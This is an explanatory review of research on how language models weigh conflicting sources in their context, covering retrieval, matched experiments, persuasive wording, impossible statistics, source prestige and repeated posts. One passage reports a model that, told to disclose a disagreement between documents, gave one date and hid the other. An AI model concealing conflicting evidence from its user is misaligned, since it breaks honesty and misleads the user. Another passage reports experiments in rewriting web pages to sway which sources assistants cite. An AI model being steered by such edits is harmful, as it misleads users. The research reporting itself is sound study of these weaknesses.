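# How language models settle conflicts between sources in their context

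## What it means for sources in a prompt to conflict

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Its *context* is the text it works from as it writes, which includes the user's question, the developer's instructions, earlier messages, and any documents supplied by a person or another program. Those documents often contradict each other, and the model still has to write something. It might average the sources, repeat the claim that appears most often, or use a fact about the sources, such as a date, to explain why they differ.

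A model can also draw on what it learned in training, which adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters. This lets it recall a good deal of information without a document in the prompt. Researchers call this *parametric memory*. It includes nothing from after training ended, and it is hard to correct a single fact in it or check where that fact came from.

### How documents get into the context

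*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the usual remedy its name, now shortened to RAG. The system it describes split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of a hundred words and turned each passage, as well as the question, into a list of numbers. It picked the five or ten passages whose numbers best matched the question's and joined each one to the question before the model wrote its answer. Its operators could update what the system could answer just by swapping the collection of passages.

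The original version combined the passages by an explicit formula:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, z is a retrieved passage, and the sum runs over the retrieved passages. In effect, the system runs the model on the question once per passage and averages the results, weighting each by p(z | x), which measures how well the passage matches the question. The formula has no separate term for a passage's age or its author's reliability.

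Assistants today mostly put all the retrieved documents into one context, and the model processes them together. No code sets how much each document counts. Any weighing happens inside the model, so it takes experiments to find out how it works.

### Two kinds of conflict

The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) divides the contradictions a model can meet into three kinds, and later papers such as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still use this scheme. In a *context–memory conflict*, something in the context contradicts what the model recalls from training. In an *inter-context conflict*, two or more items in the context contradict each other. The third kind involves no outside source and occurs when a model's memory yields different answers to the same question in different words. Old or false information can cause either of the first two kinds.

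*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives a simple example that is close to a context–memory conflict. A model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator tool reports 137. The model can accept the tool's figure, reject it or redo the calculation. The tool's figure is in the context, but it conflicts with the answer the model would have given unaided, which is not in the context and has no date or author to examine.

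When two documents in a prompt disagree, the model has access to both, and they often contain the facts that would settle the matter. This makes inter-context conflict the better place to look for a model that resolves disagreements rather than just picking a side. However, a model that learned one of the two answers in training may favour the document that agrees with it. Experimenters control for this by inventing the people and places in their documents, or by first asking the question without documents and excluding the items the model can already answer.

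Early research mostly studied conflicts between the context and the model's memory. *ConflictScore* (2026) and *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both describe conflicts among documents in the context as less studied.

Sources in a prompt can conflict in ordinary use. The large commercial assistants can search the web, and a single search can easily return last year's figure alongside this year's. Yang and colleagues point to news aggregation, legal reasoning and medical decision support. Some of the cases they collected pair two lines of clinical reasoning that reach different diagnoses for the same patient. Conflicts also arise among agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools, because one agent's conclusion often becomes another's evidence. A single agent can also face conflicting sources. *Navigating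 Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) concerns agents whose stored memories contradict their written procedures, where neither has obvious authority over the other.

### The Sunday bus

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a bus runs on Sundays, and the search returns four pages. Three of them (a hotel's site, a tourist guide and a village noticeboard) list six Sunday departures, all copied from last year's timetable. The fourth is a notice from the bus company, dated this month, withdrawing the Sunday service.

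*Pooling* means combining all the sources into one weighted average or middle position. Suppose the model would put the chance of a Sunday bus at 0.9 after reading any one of the three timetable pages alone, and at 0.1 after reading only the notice. With equal weights, the average is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.7, so the answer is that the bus probably runs. If the question is how many buses run, averaging six, six, six and zero gives 4.5, a number that appears on none of the pages and that the company has never run.

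Averaging suits sources that are all imperfect estimates of the same quantity. If four passengers each estimate how long the journey takes, some will guess high and some low, and the average will probably be more accurate than most of the guesses. Conciliationists in philosophy support something similar, holding that people should move towards the view of an equally competent person who disagrees with them. Averaging doesn't suit the hotel's page and the company's notice, because they describe the bus service in two different years.

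Going by *popularity* means counting how many sources, repetitions or followers a claim has, regardless of its grounds. With three pages against one, the answer is "yes, six buses", without qualification. Counting is useful when several people have each checked a claim for themselves, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake, but the hotel and the tourist guide did not check. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, cite the newsroom's two-source rule, under which a journalist counts independent sources and ignores how many outlets printed the story. To measure how common copying is, they used software to compare articles, and it matched nearly one in five of a sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the software had access to only part of the archive.

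The bus pages share a *lineage*, the path from an original observation to a report. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) distinguishes the number of records a search returns from the number of separate origins behind them for the claim in question. The bus search returned four records with two origins. The number of origins depends on the claim, because the hotel may have copied the timetable and still be the best authority on its own check-in times.

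The remaining way is to find a *resolving feature*, a fact about the sources or the situation that explains why they differ and which of them applies to the question. This gives the right answer, "no", but it requires checking the pages' origin as well as their dates. The three pages share an origin, so they count as one source, which leaves one against one, a tie that counting can't settle. The date breaks the tie and explains the disagreement, because the timetable was correct last year and the company has since changed the service. The sources may each be correct about the year they describe. When the disagreeing sources are scientific studies, statisticians call a study characteristic on which the result depends a moderator, and they have methods for testing one.

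A date resolves this conflict because bus companies replace their timetables. It would not help if the notice covered only one holiday weekend, or if the newest page were a recent copy of the old timetable. For some questions, the age of the page hardly matters. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ties the proper response to the cause of the disagreement. If some pages are out of date, the model should prefer the newest information. If the pages express rival opinions, it should lay out the debate without taking a side. A model that always trusts the newest page may therefore get the bus times right without identifying why the pages differ.

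A model can also decline to settle the matter, or settle it and mention the disagreement. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) argued early on that a model should notice a conflict, locate it, and offer the distinct answers. In the bus example, abstaining would be too cautious, since the context contains everything needed to answer. The most useful reply is probably that the bus no longer runs on Sundays, according to the company's notice from this month, and that several sites still show the old times. If the pages were two undated notices from the same company, one listing a Sunday service and the other ruling it out, the only honest reply would be that they disagree and nothing in the context shows which is current.

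A model may choose an answer without disclosing that its sources conflict. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) describe a model given one document that dates the first Pokémon game to 1996 and another that dates it to 1989. They told the model to describe any disagreement before answering, but it answered 1989 and did not mention the other date.

### Why the answer does not show how the model got there

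If the assistant answers that there is no Sunday bus, it may have used the date. But it may instead have favoured the notice because it came first in the context or looked official, or its training data may have included the news about the cuts. A yes is equally hard to interpret, because the model could have reached it by counting the sources or by pooling them and then reducing 0.7 to a one-word answer.

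*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) makes a related criticism of studies that record only whether a model changes its answer when new information arrives. A model that keeps its answer may have missed the relevant feature, noticed it but given it no weight, or given it some weight but given something else more. The second possibility is the *recognition–use gap*. For example, the model correctly identifies the newer page when asked directly, but ignores which page is newer when it answers the question about the bus.

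Two identical answers from a model can also differ in how easily new evidence would change them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer who starts with no opinion and has seen k heads in n tosses puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (k + 1) / (n + 2). This gives 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after twenty in forty. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 0.6 and the second to about 0.51.

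Asking the model to explain itself is a risky shortcut. Kawada and Kellis changed a model's answer by intervening on its internals and found that its stated judgment of the evidence could then change to match the new answer.

### Changing one thing at a time

The experiments on this subject mostly share one remedy, the *matched comparison*. The researcher writes two versions of a context that differ in a single feature, gives both to the model, and measures how far the answer moves:

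effect of the feature = P(answer | changed version) − P(answer | original version)

The probabilities can be those the model assigns to each possible next word, or they can be measured by how often it gives each answer across many matched scenarios. A few small edits to the bus example are enough to distinguish the three ways.

| Edit to the four pages | Pooling | Popularity | Using the date |
|---|---|---|---|
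| None | 0.7 that it runs | Runs | Does not run |
| Exchange the dates, so that the notice is the old page | Still 0.7 | Still "runs" | Changes to "runs" |
| Delete two of the three copies | Falls to 0.5 | A tie | Still "does not run" |
| Move the notice from last place to first | No change | No change | No change |

If the last edit changes the answer, the model is responding to position, which is not part of any of the three. Real models rarely match one column exactly, so the size of each shift is more informative than whether it occurs.

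In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) give a model two tables that disagree about a fact concerning an invented person or thing. They measure source preference as the change in each answer's probability when the tables, first shown with no source named, are attributed to two sources. They then repeat the procedure with the tables in the opposite order. Zhang and colleagues swap the past accuracy records of two disagreeing sources and measure how often the model chooses the answer from the source with the better record. They ask which source has the better record in a separate request, so that the reply cannot affect the choice. This separates cases where the model fails to identify the better record from cases where it identifies the record but does not use it.

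Keeping everything else fixed is hard. Adding copies of a report, for instance, also makes the prompt longer, which might itself change the answer. Metales and colleagues therefore included a version with three copies among seven reports about other matters, which is as long as their version with ten copies. Liu and colleagues kept the same 160 words in the same order and changed only whether they appeared as one record or as four.

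The method works even when nobody knows the right answer, because it measures changes in the answer rather than accuracy. But it doesn't show why a feature changes the answer. A model that switches when the dates switch could be reasoning about which timetable is in force, or it could just be picking the page with the later year. Another matched comparison would help, using the same four pages but asking whether the bus ran on Sundays last year. A model that uses the date to work out which page applies should go with the old timetable and answer yes, whereas one that always follows the newest page will still answer no.

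## Web pages that give opposite answers to one question

The bus company's notice was dated and came from the one organisation that decides when the bus runs, but pages about a contested question seldom offer anything so decisive. A search on whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer might return one page reporting a study that found a 13% higher risk among heavy users of sweeteners, and another quoting trade bodies that call the alarm needless. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested which of two such pages a model agrees with, and which features of a page make the model more likely to agree with it.

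### ConflictingQA

Researchers built the ConflictingQA dataset from yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 wrote to be contentious. For each question, they searched Google for statements of both answers, such as "aspartame is safe" and "aspartame is harmful". GPT-4 and Claude Instant each judged which side a page took, and the researchers kept only the pages the two models agreed on. From each page they took the passage closest in meaning to the question, about 365 words on average, and left out the web address and publication date. The version for the model Llama 2 Chat has 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

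The model under test received a question with one passage from each side. The prompt told it to use only the text supplied and to answer with a single word, yes or no. A passage's *win rate* is the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer:

win rate = pairings in which the model sides with the passage / all pairings

Each passage was paired with at least five opposing passages, and each pair appeared in both orders so that position would not decide the result. A passage with six opposing passages therefore has twelve pairings, and if the model's answer agrees with it in nine, its win rate is 0.75.

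A passage's readability and variety of vocabulary had no relation to its win rate in any of the five models. Positive or negative sentiment had at most a small effect that varied by model. The best predictor was the passage's similarity to the question, measured by comparing numerical representations of the two texts, as retrieval systems do. Similarity predicted win rate in Llama 2, Vicuna, WizardLM and Claude Instant, but not in GPT-4. The GPT-4 result is weak evidence because it is based on only 38 passages, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models.

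Pages that address a question closely may also argue their case better, so Wan and colleagues edited the passages as well. They compared each edit with a control that added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Starting a passage with a line saying the text is about the question raised its win rate substantially, although the line adds no evidence. Stuffing the passage with keywords from the question also helped. Adding scientific references, contact details or extra background had no effect or a negative one, as did rewriting the passage to sound confident, technical or objective.

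These edits do not separate relevance from style perfectly. One of the "relevance" edits added a sentence that stated the answer outright, which changes what the page claims. Some of the style edits also reduced relevance. The longest run of words shared with the question averaged 2.41 words when only an author's name and phone number were added, which leaves the passage itself unchanged, and 1.97 words after a technical rewrite. The technical rewrites may therefore have done poorly partly because they lost some of the question's wording. The result for the opening line about the question is the least ambiguous, and such a line is hard to defend as a reason to believe a page.

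*MillStone* (2025), a benchmark that measures how receptive models are to arguments in their context, argues that ConflictingQA's prompts may strongly bias the response. This possible bias is a good reason not to treat a win rate as a measure of open-mindedness. It matters less for measuring the effects of the edits, since the question is the same before and after each one.

A bigger limitation is that some of the conflicts could have been resolved, but the experiment did not let the models do so. One question was whether coral snakes live in Africa. One passage answers yes for Old World species, and another describes the coral snakes of the south-eastern United States. Two passages about the Florida panther disagree because its numbers have recovered. A careful reader would explain the difference or ask which snakes the user meant. The experiment withheld the dates and required a one-word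 answer, so a model that had worked out the explanation could not give it. The win rates therefore measure what sways a model that has to pick a side.

Website owners have a commercial interest in the same question because they want assistants to cite their pages. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested rewrites that made pages sound more authoritative or added statistics or citations, across six domains including debates. Most rewrites had little effect, and a page's position in the context mattered far more. *What Gets Cited* (2026) reports 252,000 trials on six models, in which topic match, price, recency and position had the largest effects. Signs of trustworthiness had a smaller effect, and formatting had almost none. Both studies measured which page a model cites, which is not always the page whose answer it adopts.

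### Statistics that cannot be right

Presentation mattered a great deal in a different experiment. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models from four families a workplace message thread in which four sources disagree about a number, and asked for a single estimate. In one of three scenarios, the number is the share of a company's customers who stay with it. A senior partner, a bank and another company put it at 45 to 48%, while an analyst puts it at 75%.

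The researchers varied how the analyst presented the figure. The barest message gives the number alone. A fuller one describes the method (18 months of data on 2,400 accounts) and adds a 95% confidence interval, a range of uncertainty around the estimate, of 72 to 78%. In a third version the interval is 74.97 to 75.03%, which is impossible with so few accounts. The standard formula gives

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.75 ± 0.017

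or about 73.3 to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would take some eight million accounts.

They measured the analyst's influence on a scale where 0 means that the model's estimate matches the average of the other sources and 1 means that it matches the analyst's figure:

influence = (estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

With the others averaging 46%, an estimate of 65% gives (65 − 46) / (75 − 46), or about 0.66.

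When the analyst stood alone against the other three, describing a method and giving valid statistics raised the analyst's influence by an average of 0.445 across the models, compared with the bare claim. Impossible statistics worked nearly as well, adding about 74% as much influence beyond the description of the method as valid ones did. Jargon alone was not enough, since influence stayed close to that of the bare claim when the analyst described a real technique that did not suit the task. Hints that a source had a stake in the outcome changed influence by only 0.018, though the hints were oblique ("Same model I built when I sourced them").

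Claude Opus 4.5 gave the analyst with impossible statistics an average influence of 0.67 over many trials. That average could come from pooling with unequal weights in each trial, or from adopting the analyst's figure outright in two thirds of the trials and ignoring it in the rest.

The models showed a recognition–use gap: they could often spot the problem but often failed to act on it. When they reviewed the analyst's claim on its own, all six identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of trials. In the full thread, the five models whose reasoning was available questioned it in only 12 to 29% of trials, and in roughly half to three quarters of those they still endorsed the analyst.

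The gap is clearer in some of the three scenarios than in others. In the marketing scenario, the flaw is a probability too small for an experiment with 14 regions to produce. No model identified it in more than 23% of reviews, and a model can't take into account a flaw it hasn't recognised. In the customer scenario, the better models did discount the impossible interval. Opus chose the analyst as the most credible source in 94% of trials when the method came without statistics, but in only 52% when it came with the impossible interval. The disease scenario is the strongest evidence for the gap. Five of the six models identified its flaw, an implausibly high correlation between sewage samples and clinical cases, in at least 75% of reviews. Yet Opus chose the analyst as most credible in every trial that included the flaw.

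### What happens inside the models

Pradhan and Goley also looked for the cause inside two of the models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. They used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to detect one fact from a model's internal activity. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to distinguish suitable from unsuitable methods in one scenario also worked in the others, scoring 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for impossible statistics scored about 0.87 when the model was given only the analyst's claim, but 0.52 to 0.56 when it was given the whole thread. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models can represent whether the numbers are valid, but suppress that signal when they combine sources.

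"Suppress" may be too strong, because within the customer scenario a probe on OLMo could still tell the impossible interval from the valid one almost perfectly in the full thread. The signal that disappeared was one that carried over between scenarios. The score of 0.87 overstates how general that signal was, because a probe that gets the answers consistently backwards also scores well, as happened between the disease scenario and the other two. A separate test on Qwen supports the main conclusion better. The researchers corrupted the model's internal representation of the analyst's message and then restored it layer by layer. Restoring it changed the estimate in nearly the same way whether the statistics were valid or impossible.

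They also tried to fix the problem with instructions. In one, they told the model to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. In another, they gave it a checklist of the kinds of flaw in the experiment. The table gives the analyst's influence with valid statistics, then with impossible ones.

| Model | No added instruction | Told to verify | Given the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.28 |
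| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.26 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.48 / 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.70 |

Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket scepticism, because every instruction that clearly lowered trust in impossible statistics also lowered trust in valid ones. A likely reason is that these models find fault with whatever they review. When they examined claims one at a time, they criticised every valid claim as well.

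But the difference between the two numbers measures discernment better, and the checklist increased it in all six models. For GPT-5.4 it grew from 0.10 to 0.28, with little loss of trust in valid statistics. In Qwen and OLMo the checklist raised trust in both kinds of statistics, so it did not make those models more sceptical. The instruction to verify had a much smaller effect, except in Opus. The checklist is not yet a practical remedy, because its author has to know in advance what might be wrong.

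### Encyclopedias and fan fiction

People often judge a page by the kind of source it is before they check its numbers. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models do the same. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times* to Reddit, fan fiction and unattributed rants. Every document except the unattributed ones had a matching web address, and the prompt told the models being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources.

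When a reliable and an unreliable document gave different numbers, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, gave the reliable document's number at least 92% of the time for eleven of the twelve pairings of sources. GPT-4o, which does not reason this way, did so 66 to 90% of the time. Larger models within a family were not consistently better than smaller ones.

The same models did far worse when sources did not directly contradict each other. When the only relevant document was fan fiction, and the right response was "I don't know", o3 repeated the story's figure 99.8% of the time. When o3 summarized one good and one bad document that covered different facts, it included material from the bad one 41 to 87% of the time, depending on the pairing. Models seem to compare sources only when a contradiction prompts them to.

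Writing style and web address changed together in these documents, so the test can't show which of them the models used. A further test by Ahdritz and Kleiman suggests that style contributed. They paired Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted a trivial contradiction, such as the colour of someone's shirt. These pairs differed much less in style than a newspaper report and a 4chan post, and GPT-4o's failure rate was 29%, compared with an average of 20% on the invented documents.

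Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 24% of the real pairs, mostly by answering that it did not know. In one such answer, it stated that the Reuters document was more trustworthy but still declined to choose. This is also a recognition–use gap, though declining to answer is a milder fault than repeating the wrong source.

### The wording of a single claim

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, varied one sentence instead of a whole page. They worded false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways and measured how often 16 models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, followed the statement over a fact the models had recalled correctly without it. This is a conflict between context and memory, so the results may not apply to two documents that disagree.

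Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to authority and the tone adults use with small children were more persuasive than average. Hedged claims and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive, but they also differ in meaning. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" does not assert that it is, so it is reasonable for a model to give it less weight. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false statements less often overall, but in Gemma the differences between types of wording grew with model size.

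*How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) reports that false text misleads models more in a narrative, subjective style when a question requires several steps of reasoning, and more in a formal, objective style when the model only has to match facts.

The effect of attaching a citation to a claim depends on the model. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attached real and invented references to true and false claims. On false claims, invented references reduced errors in Llama 3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini by about 7 to 14 percentage points, but increased them by up to 5 points in the Gemma models and Phi-4. On true claims, invented references increased errors in all seven models tested. The Llama, Claude and GPT models apparently became more doubtful of any claim with a reference attached. Some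 doubt was reasonable, because half of the references came from a different field from the claim. The journal's prestige made almost no difference.

### Whether the 2024 and 2026 findings disagree

Wan and colleagues found that style hardly matters, while Pradhan and Goley found that the manner of a statistical analysis matters a great deal. The findings are mostly compatible because the experiments changed different things. The 2024 style edits were meant to change a page's tone or superficial features without strengthening its case. The 2026 analyst gained a data source, a sample size and a method, which are reasons to believe a figure, and much of the added influence came from those details. But models were wrong to give credit to impossible statistics presented this way, and no edit in ConflictingQA added such statistics.

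Another difference is that both sides in ConflictingQA had several hundred words to give their reasons. The analyst's rivals in the message thread offered little more than a number, so one sentence about method stood out.

The experiments agree where they are most similar. In 2024, adding scientific references to a web page did not help it, and in 2026, describing an unsuitable technique did little to help the analyst. Models seem to respond much more to a plausible account of how someone arrived at a figure than to a scholarly tone.

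Part of the difference may come from the models, since the 2024 study used much older ones and neither study ran the other's test. The results from Puerto and colleagues suggest that changing a page's tone still had little effect in 2025, at least on which page a model cites. A direct test would add a description of method to ConflictingQA's passages, with a valid interval in one version and an impossible interval in the other, and test current models on both.

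## One official record against repeated social media posts

ConflictingQA showed models passages from web pages without the web addresses, so a model could judge a page's arguments but not its publisher. Schuster and colleagues instead named the sources and left out the arguments. They used pairs of tables that differ in a single entry, such as a date of birth, and attributed one table to a civil registry and the other to a social media user. They then showed the user's table twice.

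### Measuring the effect of a name

The tables describe 373 invented people, places, buildings, organisations and other things. The researchers changed one entry at a time to a plausible alternative, producing 7,440 conflicting pairs. They invented the sources too, including newspapers with typical American titles, agencies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, and usernames such as @GrantedMortal7505. A model can recognise what kind of source each one is but can't have learned its reputation.

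They tested 13 open-weight models (ones that anybody can download and run) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to answer with a single letter, A for one table's value or B for the other's. The researchers recorded the probability of each letter and calculated

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

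Suppose the registry dates Sarah Kim's birth to 1986 and the user dates it to 1987. With no sources given, a model that favours whichever table comes first gives 1986 a probability of 0.60 when the 1986 table is first. Adding the sources raises this to 0.80, a preference of 0.20 for the registry. In the opposite order, the probability of 1986 rises from 0.40 to 0.56, a preference of 0.16. Averaging the two preferences gives 18 percentage points and largely cancels out the bias towards the first table.

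### Which sources the models favoured

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven favoured institutions (government agencies and newspapers) over individuals (named people and social media users). The combined ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second. This ranking is sensible for a date of birth, since registries record births.

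The models also tended to favour popular sources, preferring newspapers with a circulation of 25,000 to 600,000 over those with 100 to 5,000, and accounts with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, the preference disappeared, so the models were not just picking the larger number. A large circulation may be weak evidence that a newspaper can afford to check facts, but a follower count seems less relevant to when Sarah Kim was born. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

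Popularity has a less consistent effect when models choose between articles. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories with the same content but different sources, asking which had the higher journalistic standards. When follower counts replaced the outlets' names, some models favoured larger accounts and others favoured smaller ones. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured smaller accounts when asked about the accounts directly, but larger ones when it chose between stories.

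Real outlet names strongly influenced the models' choices. In a test on 3,855 news events, Khan and colleagues gave models a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article and asked them to pick one. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which articles the models picked. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

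Some of these preferences varied reasonably by subject. When the same research paper appeared under different journals' names, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health research but 19% for computer vision. This is closer to using a feature that helps resolve the conflict than to following prestige, because a medical journal's standing is weak evidence about work on computer vision.

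A model's preference for a source can also outweigh a difference in quality. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models that searched for items on a user's behalf. The models chose an item that met one fewer requirement than its rival about two thirds of the time when it came from a favoured source and the rival came from a disfavoured one. When the sources were swapped, they almost never chose the worse item.

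A model has no reason to choose either of two tables without sources, so it should decline to answer. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of their 13 models gave it a probability below 4%. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than 50%, at 59%. Naming the sources made little difference to how most models used this option, and the ranking of sources stayed the same in 11 of the 13.

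### When two sources should outweigh one

Whether two users ought to outweigh a registry depends on how accurate they are and whether each checked the fact separately. The usual starting point is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If three independent sources are each right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

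0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any of the three alone. When the sources are usually wrong, the majority is less accurate than any one of them. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

When sources differ in accuracy, odds are easier to work with. If the two answers start out equally likely, an independent source with accuracy r multiplies the odds of its answer by r / (1 − r). A registry that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9.

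| Sources against the registry | Their combined factor | Chance that the registry is right |
|---|---|---|
| One user, 60% accurate | 1.5 | 86% |
| Two independent users, 60% accurate | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 80% |
| Two independent users, 75% accurate | 3 × 3 = 9 | 50% |
| Two independent users, 80% accurate | 4 × 4 = 16 | 36% |
| One user, 60% accurate, posting twice | 1.5 | 86% |

A model should side with the registry against two users who are each right 60% of the time, but with the users if each is right 80% of the time. More users can make up for lower accuracy, but it would take six independent users at 60% to outweigh the registry. Copies of a post don't change the odds, however many there are.

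Many real cases fall between a copy and an independent report. Two users might each read the same noticeboard, and one might misread it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports add when each is right 65% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, a second report that agrees with the first adds about half as much evidence as an independent one, and a third report adds about a sixth as much.

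### The same post twice

Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media in three ways. In the first, two users each posted the same table. In the second, a single table carried both users' names. In the third, the same table appeared twice under one username. They measured how far the average source preference moved from a baseline in which one user's table appeared once.

| | Table shown once | Table shown twice |
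|---|---|---|
| One user | Starting point | 30.04 points |
| Two users | 6.17 points | 33.90 points |

When the social media table appeared twice, all the models switched from favouring the government agency to favouring social media, even if both copies came from the same user. When the table appeared only once but was attributed to two users, the models still favoured the government agency.

Once the table appeared twice, naming a second user added only about four points (33.90 − 30.04). Repeating the table alone had an effect of 30.04 points, nearly five times the 6.17 points from adding a second user. These are averages of absolute changes, so the 6.17 could include models that moved in the opposite direction.

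The small effect of the second user, 6.17 points, is defensible. Two people who post the same table word for word have probably copied it from each other or from somewhere else. Even if they were independent and each right 60% of the time, the second should lower the chance that the registry is right by only about six points, from 86% to 80%. This comparison is rough, because nobody told the models how accurate the sources were. The 30.04-point effect of a repeated post is not defensible, since the user has given no new reason to believe the date.

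Schuster and colleagues compare this with the *illusory truth effect*, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it before. Most models even favoured a table marked "No source available" over one with a named source when the unsourced table appeared twice.

It is less clear that the repeated words are what matters, because a second copy also adds a second record. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that adding records has its own effect. Splitting text from one document into four records, without repeating anything, raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points in four small models. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The models in the social media test may have been responding to the number of tables as much as to the repeated text. Printing the facts twice inside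 a single table would help distinguish the two effects.

### Repetition without a rival

Metales and colleagues tested the effect of repeating a claim that no source disputed. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, presented as reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of claims that the models accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
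|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% |
| Phi-4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, since nothing in the prompts distinguished the two. The interesting comparison is therefore between columns, because a model that counted evidence correctly would treat copies of a report the same as a single report.

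Llama 3.2 3B is also one of the 13 models in the social media test, but here three copies from one outlet affected its answers no more than one report did. It responded to the number of outlets, and a note that all three had reprinted the same wire story made no difference. Phi-4 responded to both repetition and the number of outlets. The results may differ between the two tests partly because Metales and colleagues let the models reject a claim outright. The social media test made them choose between two dates, so even a small effect of repetition could decide the answer.

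Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. Three reprints of one story are worth as much as one report, so the model should have accepted about as many false claims as it did after a single report, which was 64%. With the note attached, it accepted none of them, and it rejected the true claims as well. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning rather than as help with counting sources.

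Repeating a document in different words can also persuade a model. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contentious yes-or-no questions with 15,058 passages from the web. Naphade first recorded each model's answer without documents, then added up to ten passages that opposed it, either separate documents or paraphrases of one document. In four models, separate documents changed 63 to 68% of answers, while paraphrases changed 70 to 77%.

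Paraphrases had an advantage only once there were several of them. In Llama 3.1 70B, one or two separate documents changed more answers than the same number of paraphrases, but with larger numbers, paraphrases changed more. This counts against the idea that the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, were simply clearer than the original web pages. If they were, a single paraphrase should have changed more answers than a single original.

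The main GroupQA test is a conflict between context and memory. When Naphade began with one passage on each side, models needed more evidence to change their answers, and the effect of extra paraphrases faded sooner. In this setup, separate documents influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did, but this was not consistent in the smaller models. Including both sides in the context apparently helps, but it did not protect models in the social media test, possibly because web passages contain arguments a model can compare, while the tables contain only a value and a name.

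Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked small and medium-sized models about invented events and gave them up to five documents that all supported the right answer. Exact copies and paraphrases did not significantly improve accuracy, but documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post about the same event, improved it by 17 to 47%. Models can benefit from varied sources and still give too much weight to copies when they have to choose between two answers.

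### Teaching models to discount copies

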